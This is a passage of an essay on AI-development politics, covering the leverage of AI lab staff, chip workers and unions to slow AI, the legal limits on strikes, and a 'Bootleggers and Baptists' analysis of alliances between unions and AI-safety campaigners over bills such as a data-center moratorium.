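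The workers with the most power over AI development are the researchers and engineers at the leading companies. They are few and hard to replace, and they know which projects are dangerous. OpenAI's staff showed this power in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days.

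The employees did not use that power to slow AI down. Many of them owned shares or expected to, and a sale that would let them cash in some of those shares depended on the company surviving. The shares work like a buyout paid in advance, because an engineer with $3 million in shares would lose $1.5 million if a pause halved their price.

Some lab staff want restraint. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement asking the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI risk. But signing a statement does not stop a training run, and an employee who resigns alone loses any influence over later ones. A coordinated refusal to work would be far more effective, and workers usually organize one through a union.

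The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google's decision to drop its pledge not to develop AI for weapons and surveillance, and to its dealings with the Israeli military. Their demands are mostly about who may use AI and for what, but a union that could enforce them could later demand limits on AI training as well.

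The law would make that difficult. In the United States, an employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products to develop. A union can raise the subject but cannot hold up a contract over it. British law protects strikes over employment matters, but not strikes whose main purpose is political. DeepMind's researchers might have to argue that a dangerous training run was also a workplace safety issue, and a court could easily disagree.

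Their leverage may also be temporary. If AI takes over most of the research, employers will no longer need the staff's skill, as happened to the glass blowers. So lab staff who want the power to stop a dangerous project would do better to organize early.

Chip workers are at another chokepoint, because a handful of factories in East Asia make nearly all the most advanced AI chips and the memory they use. But these workers gain from the AI boom. In September 2025 the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix agreed with its union to pay a tenth of its operating profit as bonuses, which gives every member a direct interest in AI companies buying more memory. Electricians could delay new data centers, but they earn their living building them.

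The people who lose most from AI have the least power over its development. A graduate who cannot find a first job in programming has no work to withhold from an AI company. The croppers and dockworkers, by contrast, worked where employers wanted to use the machines. Most workers who could halt AI development would have to act against their financial interests, out of principle or fear for their own lives.

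### What unions could still contribute

Unions without a chokepoint can still influence legislators through their members' votes. The AFL-CIO's member unions represent nearly 15 million workers, equal to almost a tenth of the votes cast in the 2024 presidential election. Many of these workers will disagree with their leaders or care more about other issues. But AI safety organizations have few members, and a legislator who can ignore a letter from researchers may not want to ignore teachers and nurses.

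Unions have helped the safety cause most in the fights over preemption. In June 2026 Weingarten and Sara Nelson, the president of the flight attendants' union, rejected the Great American AI Act with a "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. The draft mainly threatened state laws on AI development, so the unions were helping to defend safety laws that did little for their own members.

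They said they opposed the bill because it favored AI companies at workers' expense. They might accept a version with more money or stronger rights for workers. But blocking a bill in Congress is usually easier than passing one, so their opposition could help the safety campaigners a lot while it lasts.

Limits on deployment could also slow development by reducing what AI companies expect to earn. A company that expected a $10 billion training run to bring in $15 billion would still go ahead if labor laws cut that revenue by 20 percent, to $12 billion, but not if they cut it by 40 percent, to $9 billion. The restrictions so far cover a small part of the AI market, so they probably have little effect on development. Laws that kept people in most office jobs could have a much larger effect, although a company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions might build it anyway.

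### How the alliance could fail

AI companies could pay unions to drop out of these campaigns. The construction unions already have agreements with OpenAI, and the AFT runs a training program with three AI companies. Writers may receive a share of the fees for licensing scripts. Sanders himself proposed a public wealth fund in June 2026, funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund kept AI shares, every citizen would gain a little from the industry's growth, much as dockworkers gained from containers, and might be less willing to stop it.

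Development could also move abroad. According to NPR, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not accept a moratorium because China would overtake it. When ships left London for Felixstowe, London's dockers lost their jobs, but the rest of the country still got its goods. If the most dangerous AI research moved to another country, Americans would still face much of the danger. A national pause could buy time while foreign companies caught up, but a lasting ban would need other countries to join, which is why the Sanders bill calls for international agreements.

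Success on jobs could also reduce political pressure for safety measures. A governor who signs five labor bills can say that he has acted on AI. Voters who hear that the law now protects teachers and truck drivers may assume that somebody has also dealt with the dangerous systems. Newsom's decisions in September 2024 suggest that a politician can easily separate jobs from safety.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

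The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In the American South, Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited from the same laws because they could sell liquor illegally while the stores were shut. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to keep supporting it.

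People disagree about who the Baptists and the bootleggers are in AI. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called the safety campaigners Baptists and the heads of AI companies bootleggers, who would profit if regulation kept out smaller rivals. In an alliance between the campaigners and unions, the unions would be the bootleggers. That label fits most of what unions have asked for, though it is a little unfair to a union like SAG-AFTRA, which supported SB 1047 without any obvious gain for its members.

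Yandle's theory suggests that such alliances work when one law serves both groups, and that the group with money at stake often shapes the details. For example, in 1977 Congress in effect required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal from the West. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler showed in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that environmentalists had allied with eastern coal producers and the United Mine Workers, whose members dug the dirtier coal. The rule protected eastern jobs, but it was an expensive way to cut pollution and risked making the air dirtier in some places.

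The data center moratorium could go the same way. Sanders' office described it in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". On the day he introduced it, Sanders wrote that it would last "until we protect working people", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Unions and catastrophic-risk campaigners can both support a pause on those terms, but they may disagree about when to end it. If Congress lifted the moratorium in return for retraining money and a rule against automated dismissals, many unions could reasonably accept that, and the AI companies could start building again without making their systems any safer.
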